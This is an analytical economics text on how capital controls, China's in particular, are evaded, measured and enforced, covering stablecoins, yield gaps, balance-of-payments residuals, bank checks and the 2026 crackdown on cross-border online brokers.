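Stablecoins also have weak points, which may be easier to supervise than a network of dealers. Someone who starts with crowns has to exchange them for tokens somewhere, often at a centralised exchange, a company that holds its customers' money and matches buyers with sellers. Ahmed and Aldasoro cite an estimate that more than 70 per cent of net stablecoin purchases with ordinary money on these exchanges between 2021 and 2025 used currencies other than the dollar.

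An exchange that accepts crowns generally needs a bank account in crowns, even if its headquarters are abroad. The government can therefore make a licence a condition of having the account. It can then turn the exchange into an authorised intermediary by requiring it to check identities, report large purchases or apply the annual allowance, much as it does with a bank.

Stablecoin issuers are another point of control. Tether and Circle, the companies behind the two largest stablecoins, can freeze the tokens at an address and have done so at the request of police. No one can do this with Bitcoin, which has no issuer. But to have stablecoins frozen for breaches of its exchange controls, a government would first have to find out which addresses belonged to its residents. It would then have to persuade a foreign company, or that company's regulator, to treat the breach as seriously as theft or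 fraud. The cross-country studies offer no evidence on whether freezing has ever discouraged this kind of evasion.

Evidence on licensing is also scarce. The Latin American rules in the last row of the table include a requirement that firms get a licence before offering stablecoins, and no reduction was visible after the four countries introduced their rules. A buyer turned away by a licensed exchange can still find a private seller, pay by bank transfer and receive the tokens directly. To the bank, this looks like one person paying another. As with the underground banks, the supervisor would have to recognise the seller from a pattern of many small payments.

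China went much further than licensing, closing its domestic crypto exchanges in 2017 and banning crypto trading altogether in 2021. Auer and colleagues observed that activity moved from China to countries such as India, Indonesia and Türkiye as the rules tightened, which is the clearest sign in these studies that strict rules can reduce use. They also cite an estimate by Hu, Lee and Putniņš that capital flight in evasion of China's controls had accounted for more than a quarter of the trading volume on Chinese Bitcoin exchanges.

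The size of the fall is uncertain because researchers can assign crypto flows to the wrong country. A person in Shanghai who visits a foreign exchange through a virtual private network, which hides the user's location, will appear in the figures as a visitor from elsewhere. Some of the activity that seems to have left China may therefore still be there.

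## Measuring how much gets through

Estimates of fake trade, disguised travel spending and crypto flows each cover one route across the border. To judge the controls as a whole, economists also compare prices on the two sides of the border and search the national accounts for missing money, because these measures pick up routes nobody has found. Many studies, though, start with an index of the rules.

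### Rules on paper and openness in fact

Economists distinguish de jure measures, which record a country's rules, from de facto measures, which record how much money moves or how far prices diverge. The Chinn-Ito index, which Patnaik and colleagues compared with false invoicing, is de jure. It draws on the IMF's annual report, which records whether a country has more than one exchange rate, restricts current transactions, restricts capital transactions or makes exporters surrender their earnings. *Notes on The Chinn-Ito Financial Openness Index* (Ito and Chinn, 2026) explains that the index combines these yes-or-no entries by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures the most variation among countries.

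In the data for 2023, scores run from −1.94 to 2.28, and 53 countries share the top score. China scores −1.25, the same as 58 others, including Brazil, Fiji, India and Russia. Deciding whether an entry should be yes or no can require judgement. From 2005 several rich countries reported what appear to be sanctions against terrorist states as capital controls. Ito and Chinn decided these countries had not imposed controls in any economically meaningful way, and overrode the entries for the United States, Germany and others. They also recalculate every past score in each edition, so researchers cannot mix scores from different editions.

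The Chinn-Ito index does not distinguish a charge on money coming in, such as Chile's deposit, from a ban on money going out. *Capital control measures* (Fernández, Klein and colleagues, 2016) records inflow and outflow controls separately for ten types of asset in 100 countries from 1995 to 2013. Its entries are yes or no, so they do not show how strict a control is. Erten and colleagues point out that a country that raises a tax from one year to the next keeps the same score. Brazil's two tax rises in October 2010, for example, would not appear.

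According to Menzie Chinn's blog, Econbrowser, the main de jure indices move together in the aggregate. But for single countries and years, changes in the Chinn-Ito index have a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.29 with changes in the others. Two researchers using different indices could easily disagree about whether a country had tightened its controls in a given year.

One common de facto measure adds a country's foreign assets to its foreign liabilities and divides by its output. At the end of 2025 China had about $11.8 trillion of assets and $7.7 trillion of liabilities, according to the Bank of Finland's *China's current account surplus hit an all-time high last year* (BOFIT, 2026). The sum is roughly a year's output, which seems high for a country near the bottom of the Chinn-Ito ranking. But it includes the central bank's $3.74 trillion of reserves and factories that the government invited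 foreigners to build. Volumes also respond to trade, profits and fear, so they are a poor measure of policy. Erten and colleagues note that most researchers therefore prefer measures based on the rules.

### The same money at two prices

Price measures are based on the idea that if people could move money freely, a currency would cost the same on both sides of the border. Anyone could buy it where it was cheap and sell it where it was expensive until the prices matched. The most direct measure is the onshore-offshore spread, such as the 1 per cent discount on the yuan in Hong Kong in December 2015.

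Many controlled currencies have no legal offshore market but do have a street price. If the bank sells dollars at ten crowns and a street dealer charges 12.50, the black-market premium is 25 per cent. The premium reflects the dealer's risk of arrest as well as customers' wish to get out of crowns. It also rises if banks run short of dollars for permitted purposes, because parents who cannot get dollars for tuition on time will go to the dealer too.

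Stablecoins provide a similar gauge, with the advantage of public prices. *Stablecoin flows and spillovers to FX markets* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, compared the cost of dollars bought through four stablecoins with their cost in the ordinary currency market, covering 27 currencies and 64 exchanges from 2021 to 2025. It found large and persistent gaps, widest in emerging-market currencies. A 1 per cent rise in net stablecoin inflows widened the gap by 0.4 percentage points, because the firms that trade between the two markets have limited capital. The gap can therefore jump when demand surges or these firms lose money, even if the rules haven't changed.

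### Interest rates hidden in forward contracts

To estimate what a saver could earn by moving money for a year, economists use forward contracts, in which two parties fix a rate now for an exchange later. A spread in today's prices does not show that return. Traders outside China long used non-deliverable forwards, in which no yuan change hands and the losing side pays the difference in dollars when the contract ends.

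Suppose, with invented figures, that dollar deposits pay 4 per cent, a dollar costs 7.00 yuan today, and the offshore price for delivery in a year is 6.90. Someone with 7 million yuan offshore could change it into $1 million, earn $40,000 in interest, and fix the rate for the return now. The $1.04 million would become 7.176 million yuan, a return of 2.5 per cent. The general formula for the implied yuan interest rate is

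*i*(implied) = (1 + *i*(dollar)) × *F*/*S* − 1,

where *S* is today's rate and *F* the forward rate. Here it gives 1.04 × 6.90/7.00 − 1, or about 2.5 per cent.

If yuan interest on the mainland is 1.5 per cent, a gap of one percentage point remains. A firm that could borrow 7 million yuan there and take it out would owe 7.105 million after a year and have 71,000 left after repaying the loan, with no exchange-rate risk. If enough firms did this, their borrowing would push up the mainland interest rate and their forward sales of dollars would push down the forward rate. If the mainland rate stayed at 1.5 per cent, the gap would close when the forward rate reached about 6.83.

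A lasting gap therefore shows that the controls bind, meaning they stop people from making trades they would otherwise make. Its size also gives a rough idea of what evasion costs. If firms could get any amount past the controls for half a per cent, they would keep doing so until the gap on a one-year investment had fallen to about half a percentage point. The gap does not show how much money gets through at that price.

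### China's gaps from 1999 to 2007

In *Do China's capital controls still bind?*, Ma and McCauley (2007) applied this test to the yuan. The average absolute gap between the three-month mainland rate and the rate implied offshore was 3.1 percentage points from 1999 to 2006. The comparable gap for the Japanese yen was 0.2 to 0.3 points before Japan lifted its controls in the early 1980s.

The sign of the gap between the offshore and mainland rates depended on which way people wanted to move money. After the Asian crisis, traders expected the yuan to fall, and the offshore rate was above the mainland rate. From 2003 they expected it to rise, and the offshore rate dropped well below the mainland rate. The gap reached eight percentage points in mid-2005, when the implied offshore rate was far below zero. Foreigners could not hold yuan on the mainland, so some were in effect paying interest to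 bet that the currency would rise.

Ma and McCauley checked whether something other than controls could explain such gaps. Trading costs in thin markets can leave a gap of about a quarter of a point even where controls have no effect. Differences in default risk were tiny, since insuring Chinese government debt cost only about 0.05 points a year more than insuring the debt of big international banks. They still found an average gap of 2.5 points between April 2004 and November 2006 when they compared one-year instruments, which traded more actively than the three-month ones.

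Inactive Chinese banks don't explain the gap either, because multinational firms had a legal way to profit from it. A foreign firm could leave its Chinese subsidiary's profits on the mainland, earning the higher yuan rate, and borrow dollars abroad in place of the dividend. It could then sell yuan forward to lock in the gain. Foreign investors seem to have done something similar, since their recorded dividend and interest receipts from China stayed at about $25 billion a year after 2001 while China's foreign debt and equity liabilities doubled. But these flows were too small to close the gap.

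In July 2005 China loosened its peg to the dollar, and the gap soon shrank to between one and two percentage points. Ma and McCauley attribute most of the narrowing to policy rather than to failing controls. Chinese officials had let yuan interest rates fall three to four percentage points below rising American rates, and then steered traders to expect the yuan to gain 3 to 4 per cent a year. The expected gain offset the lower interest, so there was less reason to move money in either direction.

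Leakage probably caused part of the narrowing. China opened a mainland forward market in late 2005, and its rules limited banks' spot positions in foreign currency but not their forward positions. Banks present in both markets could buy yuan forward on the mainland and sell it forward offshore at a better price. The authorities closed the loophole in the third quarter of 2006. By January 2007 the gap was back at two to three points, as traders reacted to faster appreciation of the yuan.

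### Whether a yield gap amounts to success

The trilemma suggests a further test, which is whether China could set its own interest rate while it kept the yuan pegged to the dollar. Ma and McCauley compared three-month interbank rates with the dollar rate between January 1999 and March 2006:

| Economy | Exchange rate | Average gap from dollar rate | Correlation with dollar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
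| China | Pegged to the dollar until July 2005, with controls | 1.7 points | 0.21 |
| Hong Kong | Pegged to the dollar, no controls | 0.5 points | 0.97 |
| Euro area | Floating, no controls | 1.4 points | 0.60 |

China's interest rate followed the American one no more closely than the euro area's did, even though China pegged its currency to the dollar and the euro area did not. This is strong evidence that the controls let China set its own interest rate, as they were meant to.

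Other countries had gained less from their capital controls. Dooley (1996) reviewed earlier research in *A Survey of Academic Literature on Controls over International Capital Transactions* and found that controls had been effective in the narrow sense of influencing yield gaps. Dooley saw little evidence that they had helped governments reach their goals, except by reducing what governments paid on their own debt, and no evidence that they had made people better off in the way theory proposed. These findings are compatible because a government can have room to choose its interest rate, as a yield gap shows, and still choose badly.

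Later work on China found that the link between the gap and illicit money was unstable. *China's capital flight* (Cheung, Steinkamp and Westermann, 2016) estimated hidden flows each quarter from 1998 to mid-2014. As expected, less money left China when yuan assets paid more than dollar assets after hedging costs. This response weakened after 2007, especially for money moved through false invoices. Cheung and colleagues link the change partly to the Federal Reserve's bond purchases and to exchange-rate swings. The gap persisted into the years that Hu and Yuan studied.

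### Errors and omissions

A government losing dollars will want to know the amount as well as the price. It will usually look at the balance of payments, a country's record of its transactions with the rest of the world, in which each transaction is entered twice. If the pump-maker exports $200,000 of pumps, statisticians record the goods in the current account and the money received, which is a claim on foreigners, in the financial account. The two sides would match if the records were complete, but in practice they never do, so statisticians add a line called "errors and omissions" to make the total zero.

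Suppose the pump-maker declares the full $200,000 to customs but secretly leaves $50,000 abroad. Customs records $200,000 of exports, the banks report $150,000, and the missing $50,000 appears as a negative entry in errors and omissions. If the firm instead declares only $150,000 to customs, as it did with the false invoice, the two records agree and the $50,000 left abroad does not appear in errors and omissions.

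The errors and omissions line is purely a remainder, and China's State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE) publishes its first quarterly estimates before calculating it. For the second quarter of 2026, SAFE (2026) initially reported a current account surplus of 1,333.7 billion yuan and an equal capital and financial account deficit that included errors. Six weeks later, 金融界's *国家外汇局：2026年二季度中国经常账户顺差1937亿美元* (2026) reported a surplus of $193.7 billion and a deficit, without errors, of $157.1 billion, which leaves an unexplained outflow of $36.6 billion.

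In 2015 the remainder was far larger. China reported a net financial outflow of $143 billion, but its current account implied one of $331 billion, according to Liberty Street Economics' *The Turnaround in Private and Public Financial Outflows from China* (2016). The New York Fed's economists preferred the larger figure because imports and exports pass through customs and are easier to count than financial flows. SAFE's *BOP 2015* (2016) put errors and omissions at −$188.2 billion, or 5 per cent of the country's goods trade, and its *BOP 2016* (2017) put them at −$222.7 billion for 2016, or 6.4 per cent. These first-published figures are roughly 1.7 and 2 per cent of GDP.

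Wong's estimate of disguised travel spending comes on top of that, because such spending had matching entries on both sides of the accounts and so never reached the errors line. The 2017 revision of the travel figures would not have changed that line either, since it raised one account and lowered the other by the same amount.

The errors and omissions line also mixes hidden money with ordinary mistakes. If the euro falls against the dollar, the dollar value of a central bank's euro reserves falls too, and some of that loss can end up there even though no money has moved. Ma and McCauley suspected this was behind an odd outflow in 2005, when traders were betting on a stronger yuan. Hidden inflows and outflows also cancel each other out, as they do in trade records.

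### The residual method

The World Bank's residual method casts a wider net. It compares the foreign money a country has received with the uses that officials can account for:

*capital flight* = Δ*D* + *FDI* − *CAD* − Δ*R*,

where Δ*D* is the rise in foreign debt, *FDI* net foreign direct investment, *CAD* the current account deficit and Δ*R* the rise in official reserves. Suppose the crown country borrows $6 billion abroad and receives $4 billion of direct investment. It spends $5 billion on its current account deficit and adds $2 billion to its reserves. The remaining $3 billion has gone somewhere, and the method counts it as capital flight.

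Some of that $3 billion may have left legally, because the formula leaves out residents' recorded purchases of foreign shares and their recorded loans and deposits abroad. An insurance company that buys American bonds under an official quota therefore adds to measured "capital flight". SAFE's published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect if all foreign holdings of Chinese securities are treated as debt. The 2025 column comes from SAFE (2026).

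| Billions of dollars, outflow positive | 2015 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual method | 391 | 665 | 637 |
| of which recorded securities, loans and deposits | 201 | 437 | 651 |
| of which errors and omissions | 188 | 223 | −39 |

Financial derivatives account for the small differences. The residual method shows almost as much capital flight in 2025 as in 2016, while the errors line shows a small unexplained inflow in 2025. Most of what the residual method counted in 2025 had gone through banks and investment channels that the regulator could see, and a large outflow is not necessarily evasion if officials have allowed it. BOFIT reports that residents bought about $360 billion of foreign securities that year.

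SAFE (2026) reported errors and omissions of +$3.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and −$36.6 billion for the second, a total of −$32.8 billion for the half-year. The second-quarter figure is the largest of the recent outflows, but it covers only one quarter, and SAFE regularly revises its figures.

A cruder version of the method compares trade surpluses with the change in a country's net foreign wealth. According to an opinion article in Gulf Times, China ran surpluses of $1.28 trillion from early 2011 to the third quarter of 2016, while its net foreign assets fell by $12.4 billion. The article described about $1.3 trillion of foreign assets as having "disappeared", though it attributed only part of the gap to errors and omissions.

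The same calculation for 2026 shows how misleading this method can be. In the first half of the year, China had a surplus of $378 billion, and its net foreign assets fell by roughly $250 billion, judging by the end-of-June totals and growth rates in 刘 (2026), *今年上半年我国经常账户收支总额同比增长16%*. By that reasoning, over $600 billion went missing in six months, but errors and omissions came to only $33 billion. Most of the difference must reflect changes in the value of existing holdings. If Chinese shares rise, for instance, the country owes its foreign shareholders more without any money moving.

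The size of China's current account surplus is also disputed. In 2023 the journalist Matthew Klein, in *The Threat from China's Capital Flight*, estimated that as much as $500 billion a year was leaving China outside the official financial accounts. CFR's *China's Current Account Surplus Is Likely Much Bigger Than Reported* argues that the official surplus is significantly too low. If so, each missing dollar of surplus adds a dollar to the unexplained outflow, even if the reported errors line is small. Brookings' *China's Achilles' heel* calls the understatement argument "a red herring" and holds that a country with a trade surplus and a nearly fixed exchange rate must have large outflows by definition. This is a good reason not to treat every outflow as flight, but it does not settle whether the surplus is correctly measured.

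### Reading the measures together

Cheung and colleagues compared residual-method estimates for China with misinvoicing estimates from mirror statistics and found a correlation of −0.04. After about 2009 the estimates had opposite signs, with false invoices apparently bringing money in while the residual method showed it leaving. The two methods cover different routes, and probably different people, so a researcher who used only one could have got the direction wrong.

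Where prices and flows disagree, Ma and McCauley give more weight to prices, because nobody can tell from a flow alone how large it would have to be to close the price gap. This is sound advice for a government defending its interest rate but less useful for one defending its reserves. China's reserves fell by $787 billion through transactions in 2015 and 2016, even though the yuan still had different prices on the mainland and in Hong Kong. Much of the money also left legally. In 2015 foreigners reduced their loans, deposits and trade credit to China by $351.5 billion.

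Narrow gaps are the hardest to interpret because they can mean that the controls have failed, that officials have lifted them, or that nobody currently wants to move money. China's yield gap was under 1.5 points in 2001 and 2002, but traders were divided about the yuan then, so the gap is little evidence of how well the controls would have worked in a rush to move money. The de jure indices can help identify a deliberate opening, but only if it was big enough to change a yes to a no in the index. If unexplained flows are heavy while the gap is closing, leakage is more likely.

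The direction of errors and omissions also helps distinguish evasion from statistical mistakes. China's averaged an outflow of $15 billion a year from 1995 to 1999, a period that included the Asian crisis, and offshore yields were above mainland ones in the two years that followed. In 2003 and 2004 they became an inflow averaging $20 billion, while offshore yields fell below mainland ones. There is no reason for statistical mistakes to change sign when the profit from evasion does. The $36.6 billion missing from the second quarter of 2026 would be better evidence of leakage if the yield gap also favoured moving money out.

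## Enforcing controls and what enforcement costs

No exchange regulator employs enough people to read every invoice, so governments leave most of the checking to banks. A clerk selling $60,000 to a steel importer reads the importer's papers and may also search the customs database to see whether the declaration exists and whether another bank has already paid against it. The bank reports the sale and keeps the papers. Months later, the regulator's inspectors check a sample of files and fine the bank if the papers do not support the payments.

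Matching payments to shipments one by one is slow, and China gave it up for trade in goods in August 2012. Its exchange regulator, SAFE, began comparing each firm's total payments with its total customs records, and sorted firms into classes A, B and C. Class A firms can pay and collect money with few documents. If a firm's payments stop matching its shipments, SAFE can move it to class B or C, where its bank has to check much more. This method saves a lot of work but detects only mismatches, so a firm that writes the same false price on its invoice and customs form can stay in class A.

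Banks are well suited to enforcing capital controls because they can lose more than they could earn from any one customer's fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank charges 0.1 per cent on a payment of $1 million, and that its licence to deal in currency is worth $50 million in future profits. The fee is $1,000, so a one in 50,000 chance of losing the licence is enough to cancel it out. Few regulators would close a large bank's currency desk over one false invoice, so the threat is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. Even so, a few hundred banks are easier to deter than several million customers.

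The arrangement also makes banks refuse too many transactions. A bank risks a fine if it passes a false invoice but loses only a small fee if it turns away a genuine one, so a cautious clerk will reject a doubtful invoice. The customer then has to find more papers, wait, or go to a dealer. Branch managers who need the business are tempted to approve too much, which is presumably why China's central bank still found 65 branches with poor checks in a single year.

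### When evasion pays

Someone who thinks about breaking the rules sets a fairly certain profit against a possible fine. Let *g* be the gain from moving the money, *c* the cost of moving it, and *F* the fine, all as shares of the sum, and let *p* be the chance of getting caught. On average, evasion pays when

*g* − *c* > *p* · *F*.

Suppose a currency is 1 per cent cheaper on one side of the border, a false invoice costs 0.2 per cent, and the fine is 30 per cent of the sum. The profit is 0.8 per cent. To make the trade unattractive, officials must catch more than about 2.7 per cent of transfers (0.8/30), the rate at which the expected fine equals the profit. The fine is realistic, since 30 per cent is the most that SAFE can charge under Chinese law in an ordinary case of moving money out illegally, though in serious cases it can charge up to the whole sum.

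The same condition gives very different results for other people. The table keeps the fine at 30 per cent and uses the crown country, where savers earn three percentage points less than they would abroad and evasion costs 4 per cent.

| Evader (invented) | Gain | Cost | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader using a 1% price gap | 1% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Saver moving money for one year | 3% | 4% | None; the trade loses money anyway |
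| Saver moving money for five years | 15% | 4% | 37% |
| Saver who expects the crown to fall from 10 to 15 per dollar | 50% | 4% | More than 100% |

In the last row, the saver profits even if the authorities are certain to find the transfer, because the 46 per cent gain exceeds the fine. A fine that works in calm years can therefore fail in a run, when the government most needs it. To deter this saver, officials would have to raise the fine or make the saver bring the dollars home, which also removes the gain. SAFE can order the money back, but it cannot easily make a foreign bank obey.

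Records help deter the smaller, repeated trades. Suppose a trader makes the 1 per cent round trip once a month for a year with the same sum, and has a 1 per cent chance of being caught each time. If officials fine only the trip they catch, the expected fines for the year come to 3.6 per cent of the sum, against profits of 9.6 per cent. If they go back through the bank's files and fine all twelve trips, the chance of catching the trader at least once is about 11 per cent and the fine is 360 per cent of the sum. The expected fine rises to about 41 per cent, more than four times the profit, even though inspectors catch no more people.

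Nobody knows the chance of detection in China, but figures already mentioned allow a crude guess. Natixis estimated that $73 billion was disguised as travel spending in 2019, and the median case published by SAFE involved $2.2 million. If all the money moved in sums of that size, there would be about 33,000 transfers a year. SAFE pursued some 370 cases against customers of underground banks in 2024, or about one for every ninety transfers. The guess could be several times too high or too low, because the figures cover different years and routes, and most families who disguise a transfer as a holiday surely move far less than $2.2 million. A rate near 1 per cent would not stop the trader in the first row of the table. People may still obey because they fear prison or dislike gambling, which the condition leaves out, or because they do not know how to find a dealer.

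### China's allowance and the tightening of 2015 to 2017

China's main rule for households is easy to enforce. Since 2007 each person has been able to change about $50,000 worth of yuan a year by showing an identity card and stating a current-account purpose, such as travel or study, without an invoice. Buying a foreign flat or foreign shares is forbidden even within this allowance, but a bank clerk is unlikely to know how a customer uses the dollars afterwards.

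On 11 August 2015 China's central bank let the yuan drop by almost 2 per cent against the dollar. Companies and savers expected it to fall further and moved money out. China's foreign-exchange reserves, which had peaked at almost $4 trillion in June 2014, fell to $3.33 trillion by the end of 2015 and to just below $3 trillion in January 2017.

The authorities tightened existing checks one route at a time, without changing the allowance or announcing a general ban. From October 2015, banks that sold dollars forward to customers had to deposit 20 per cent of the amount at the central bank without interest, which raised the cost of betting against the yuan. From 2016, holders of the main Chinese bank cards could withdraw no more than 100,000 yuan a year in cash abroad. In November 2016, SAFE lowered the threshold for vetting capital transfers abroad from $50 million to $5 million. Soon afterwards,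 the ministries in charge of foreign investment said they would closely examine takeovers of hotels, cinemas, property and football clubs.

From 1 January 2017, people who wanted to use the allowance had to sign a form that asked in detail how they would spend the money and warned that they could not use it for property, securities or life insurance abroad. Anyone who lent their allowance to someone else could go on a watch list and lose it for that year and the next two. Losing the allowance doesn't matter to a retired villager who never travels, so the penalty is a weak deterrent to professional helpers. The change probably did more to worry people who had been bending the rules for themselves.

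The outflow stopped within months. China's reserves rose to $3.14 trillion by the end of 2017. Excluding valuation changes, they grew by about $90 billion that year, after heavy losses in the previous two. Companies' non-financial direct investment abroad fell 29 per cent, from $170 billion to $120 billion.

The controls deserve only part of the credit. The dollar weakened sharply during 2017 and the yuan gained more than 6 per cent against it, so people who had sold yuan for fear it would fall no longer had a reason to. Chinese growth had also picked up, and foreigners were lending to the country again. The unexplained outflow in the errors and omissions line stayed above $200 billion in 2017, close to its level of the year before. If that line mostly measures hidden money, the tightening did little to stop it. A company that wants to buy a foreign football club needs approval from a bank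 and a ministry, while a family with a cooperative dealer can move money abroad without asking anyone. The direct investment figures fit this reading well, because officials had singled out those deals by name.

The tightening also affected honest firms. In December 2016 the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China complained that the new checks were disrupting its members' ordinary business, including dividend payments, which the IMF's Articles protect as current payments.

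### The brokers

By 2017 the authorities were watching banks, cards and takeovers, but a much smaller kind of transfer kept growing. Online brokers licensed in Hong Kong or New Zealand offered people in mainland China an app for buying American and Hong Kong shares. Customers only had to get US or Hong Kong dollars into the broker's account, and the annual allowance was one obvious source. The brokers could build the app without a mainland licence but needed one to do business with it.

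Securities Times' *老虎、富途、长桥将被严厉处罚* (2026) reports that the three best-known firms, Futu, Tiger and Longbridge, each had a foreign company that held the licence and a mainland subsidiary, in Shenzhen, Beijing and Zhejiang respectively. In this model, mainland companies recruited customers, took in applications and orders, ran the software and answered questions. Other brokers had no mainland office and accepted orders over the internet.

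On 30 December 2022 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which supervises the stock market, declared this business illegal. It barred the brokers from soliciting mainland investors or opening accounts for new ones. Existing customers could go on trading, according to The Young Reporter's *Chinese cross-border investors suffer losses* (2023). The brokers therefore kept a profitable business, with its staff, software and advertising skills still in place. Some found ways round the order, and in 2025, according to Securities Times, the illegal business was clearly growing again. The CSRC told the firms to correct this. In September 2025 Futu began asking mainland residents for proof of a foreign residence before it would open an account, according to headlines on Yicai's *富途、老虎领罚单后首个季报出炉* (2026).

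The second attempt, on 22 May 2026, reached much further. The CSRC acted with seven other agencies: the central bank, SAFE, the police ministry, the bank supervisor, the market regulator, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. The CSRC told journalists that the internet regulator removes advertising and tutorials on how to open an account, the industry ministry deals with the apps, the police investigate crimes, and the bank supervisor and SAFE handle banks and currency. Banks that provided accounts for this trade can expect a summons, and supervisors will press them to check outgoing transfers more strictly.

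Under CSRC's *Implementation Plan for the Comprehensive Rectification* (2026), for two years mainland customers may sell their holdings and withdraw the money, but may not buy or deposit. The brokers must then shut their mainland websites and apps. Customers may keep their accounts and do not have to sell. 金融界 reported that Futu, Tiger and Longbridge all stopped purchases and deposits from the mainland on 12 June 2026. The plan's "case-by-case crackdowns" are meant to strengthen deterrence, so the penalties matter beyond the three firms.

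Accounts of the motive also differ. Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said it included concern about foreign exchange "leakage" as well as the protection of small investors (Chow, 2026, *Beijing's brokerage probe to stop 'leakage', Paul Chan tells Davos Dalian event*). People close to the matter told China Daily that the aim was market order and investor protection, not tighter control of capital (Zhou, 2026, *Cross-border brokeraging reshaped*). But SAFE was among the eight agencies, and banks were given instructions about currency transfers, so it is hard to believe that capital flows played no part.

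### How large the penalties are

The CSRC proposed penalties of about 1.85 billion yuan for Futu, 411 million for Tiger's parent company, and 1.25 million for each of the two chief executives. Caixin's *China Proposes $338 Million in Penalties Against Futu, Up Fintech* (2026) rounds the corporate total to 2.3 billion yuan. The firms can contest the penalties at a hearing before the regulator decides. Yicai still described Futu's penalty as proposed on 26 August, three months after the notice, although both firms had already charged the amounts to their first-quarter accounts.

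Futu's penalty, about $271 million, equals five or six months of its revenue from mainland customers. Futu (2026) reported total revenue of $746.9 million for the first quarter of 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *多家香港券商启动内地存量业务整改，2000亿港元跨境资产怎么办* (2026), mainland customers brought in a fifth of that, or about $149 million. Tiger earned between a fifth and a quarter of its revenue from the mainland, and its penalty also equals roughly half a year of that mainland revenue.

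Hualong Net's *三家跨境券商被叫停的背后* (2026) splits Tiger's penalty into a fine of 308.1 million yuan and 103.1 million yuan of confiscated gains, so the fine is about three times the gain. A broker that expected to lose its gain and pay three times as much again when caught would still profit on average if the chance of getting caught was below one in four. The chance is far higher for a firm that advertises openly to customers, because the regulator can find it too. But the confiscated gain is only about $15 million, half or less of what Tiger earned from mainland customers in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The CSRC must have counted only some of the income, or only what remained after costs. Compared with everything the firms earned from the mainland between 2022 and 2026, a penalty of this size would look more like a cost of doing business than a punishment.

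Losing future business will probably hurt Futu and Tiger more than the fines. Guosen Securities, quoted by 虎嗅网, judged that the one-off penalties would not endanger either company's finances but that a shrinking business would hurt long-term profits. The Standard's *China to crack down on illegal cross-border securities activities* reported that shares in Futu and in Tiger's parent fell more than 30 per cent in early trading. Investors seemed to agree with Guosen, since the fall was far larger than the fines could explain.

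### Where the customers' money went

CITIC Securities estimated from the brokers' published figures that the new rules affected HK$200 billion to HK$250 billion of assets across the whole market, including cash, money-market funds and options as well as Hong Kong shares. The estimate may be low, because at the end of March mainland customers held about $26 billion at Futu and about $5.9 billion at Tiger, which together come to nearly HK$250 billion before counting Longbridge or any other broker.

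Mainland customers withdrew only a small part of their assets at first. Futu's chief executive said that customers had withdrawn a mid-single-digit percentage of all client assets because of the new rules, with mainland and Hong Kong customers each accounting for about half, according to TIKR's *Futu's Q2 Earnings Set a Trading Volume Record*. Futu (2026) reported HK$1.40 trillion of client assets at the end of June. If the percentage was five, mainland customers withdrew some HK$35 billion, or around a sixth of what they had held in March. They may have left the rest because the rules let them keep their shares but don't let anyone who sells buy again.

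Some of the withdrawn money stayed in Hong Kong. The Business Times' *Mainland Chinese savers flock to Hong Kong as regulators tighten capital controls* (2026) describes mainland visitors scrambling to move their assets from the three brokers to smaller local ones. The rules apply to services inside the mainland, so a customer who travels to Hong Kong can still buy shares there. The authorities have moved to restrict this route in Hong Kong itself. Hong Kong's securities regulator and monetary authority each issued a circular on the day of the announcement, Conventus Law notes, and several Hong Kong banks then made it harder for mainland residents to open accounts, according to Li's *Hong Kong regulators vow strict compliance as Beijing tightens capital controls* (2026).

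The CSRC wants the money to go through channels it can monitor. Mainland investors with at least 500,000 yuan can buy more than 500 Hong Kong shares through the Stock Connect link with the city's exchange, but they cannot use it to buy American or newly issued shares. They can also buy funds that invest abroad under an official quota, but popular funds on American shares limit how much each person may buy. One investor posted a picture of a plan to invest 10 yuan a day in American shares. Qualifying residents of nine cities near Hong Kong can invest up to 3 million yuan each through a wealth management scheme.

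These channels do not offer what the brokers offered. Shanghai Securities News' *境外机构非法跨境展业被“叫停”* (2026) reports that the quota for funds and other institutions stood at $176 billion at the end of April 2026 and had grown by $5.3 billion in March, its first rise in nine months. That increase is about a sixth of what the mainland customers of Futu and Tiger held. Early figures show no sign of a rush into Stock Connect either. Daily turnover by mainland investors was HK$107.3 billion in the third quarter, 30 per cent less than a year before, while the whole market fell by 11 per cent, according to 香港交易所's *截至2026年9月30日止九个月的季度业绩* (2026). This is weak evidence, because turnover counts sales as well as purchases and could fall while money flowed in.

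Futu grew outside the mainland. 金融界's *富途 2026Q3 财报* (2026) reports just over 4 million funded customers at the end of September, up 28 per cent on the year, and a 65 per cent rise in the assets of customers outside the mainland. For the regulator this is a success, since it wanted the firm out of the mainland but not out of business. It will take a few more years of data on dealers, stablecoins and false invoices to tell whether mainland savers have also given up moving money abroad.

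### What honest traders pay

All these checks also burden honest traders, because a bank has to examine real invoices to find the false ones. In *Collateral Damage* (2007), Shang-Jin Wei and Zhiwei Zhang tried to measure the damage. They compared trade between countries with the strictness of each country's exchange controls, allowing for other influences on trade, and then estimated how large a tariff would have reduced trade by the same amount.

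A country whose controls on trade payments were one standard deviation stricter, roughly the gap between an average country and a fairly strict one, lost as much trade as it would have from a tariff 14 percentage points higher. For controls on foreign exchange transactions, the figure was 11 points. On the importer's $60,000 of steel, a 14 per cent tariff would come to $8,400. No one collects this money, which represents the burden of clerks, delays, rejected papers and abandoned orders, and of suppliers who prefer customers in countries where payment arrives on time.

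The estimate probably includes some trade losses that governments intended, since they often restrict payments for imports in order to reduce imports. Countries with strict controls also tend to have slow ports and interfering officials, and a statistical comparison cannot fully separate those effects from the effects of the controls. Even half the estimate would look large beside the tiny gain from a tax on foreign debt in Bianchi's model, though that gain is a share of consumption, not a tariff rate. A control that is cheap to run and requires little paperwork, such as Chile's deposit, might avoid most of this cost.

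Chile's deposit also had a cost for smaller firms, which Kristin Forbes examined in *One Cost of the Chilean Capital Controls* (2007). Forbes used the accounts of companies listed on the Chilean stock exchange to measure how much their investment depended on the cash they had. A firm that can borrow easily invests when it sees a good project, while one that cannot has to wait until it has saved enough. While the deposit was in force, smaller listed firms invested as if they could not borrow easily. The effect was weaker for larger firms and absent before and after those years.

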